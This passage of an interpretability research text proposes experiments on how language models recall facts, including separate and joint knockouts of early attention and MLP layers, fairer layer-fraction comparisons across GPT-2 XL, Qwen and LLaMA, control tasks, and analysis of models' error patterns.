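One useful experiment would block early attention and early MLP layers at the subject's last word separately, as Choe and colleagues did, and then block both together. The measure should be the right answer's lead in score over a wrong answer, because contributions add up in scores but not in probabilities. Suppose the lead is normally 10, and blocking attention lowers it by 4 while blocking the MLP layers lowers it by 5. If the two contribute independently, blocking both should lower it by about 9. If attention only prepares the input for the MLP layers, blocking both should lower it by about 5. If each can stand in for the other, blocking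 either alone would lower the lead only a little, and blocking both would lower it a lot.

A second experiment would supply the output of either attention or the MLP layers while withholding the other's. In one test, the MLP layers would receive the early attention output as usual, but the researcher would subtract it from the vector passed to later layers. If the model still answers correctly, early attention matters only because it feeds the MLP layers. If the model fails, later layers need the attention output itself. Blocking early attention and reinserting recorded MLP outputs would show little, because those outputs already contain what attention gathered. In the reverse test, the researcher would zero the MLP outputs and restore the normal attention outputs. A correct answer would mean that the model can do without those MLP layers.

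Comparisons between models would also be fairer if each knockout blocked the same fraction of a model's layers. Choe and colleagues knocked out five layers at a time in every model, which is about 10 per cent of the layers in GPT-2 XL, 18 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 31 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Each knockout needs a control task that involves no stored facts, since removing the first attention layer of a Qwen model damages much besides fact recall. Results for individual facts matter too, because averages can hide differences between them, as the spread of tracing peaks in GPT-J shows.

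A model's mistakes could provide evidence without any intervention. When Ravfogel and colleagues made their networks too small to learn everything, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. A network with frozen starting vectors had about the same accuracy as the network with 84 per cent, but only 39 per cent of its errors were of this kind. If a large model often gives a person's birthplace when asked where they died, its vector for that person probably holds both places, and the model fails to select the right one.
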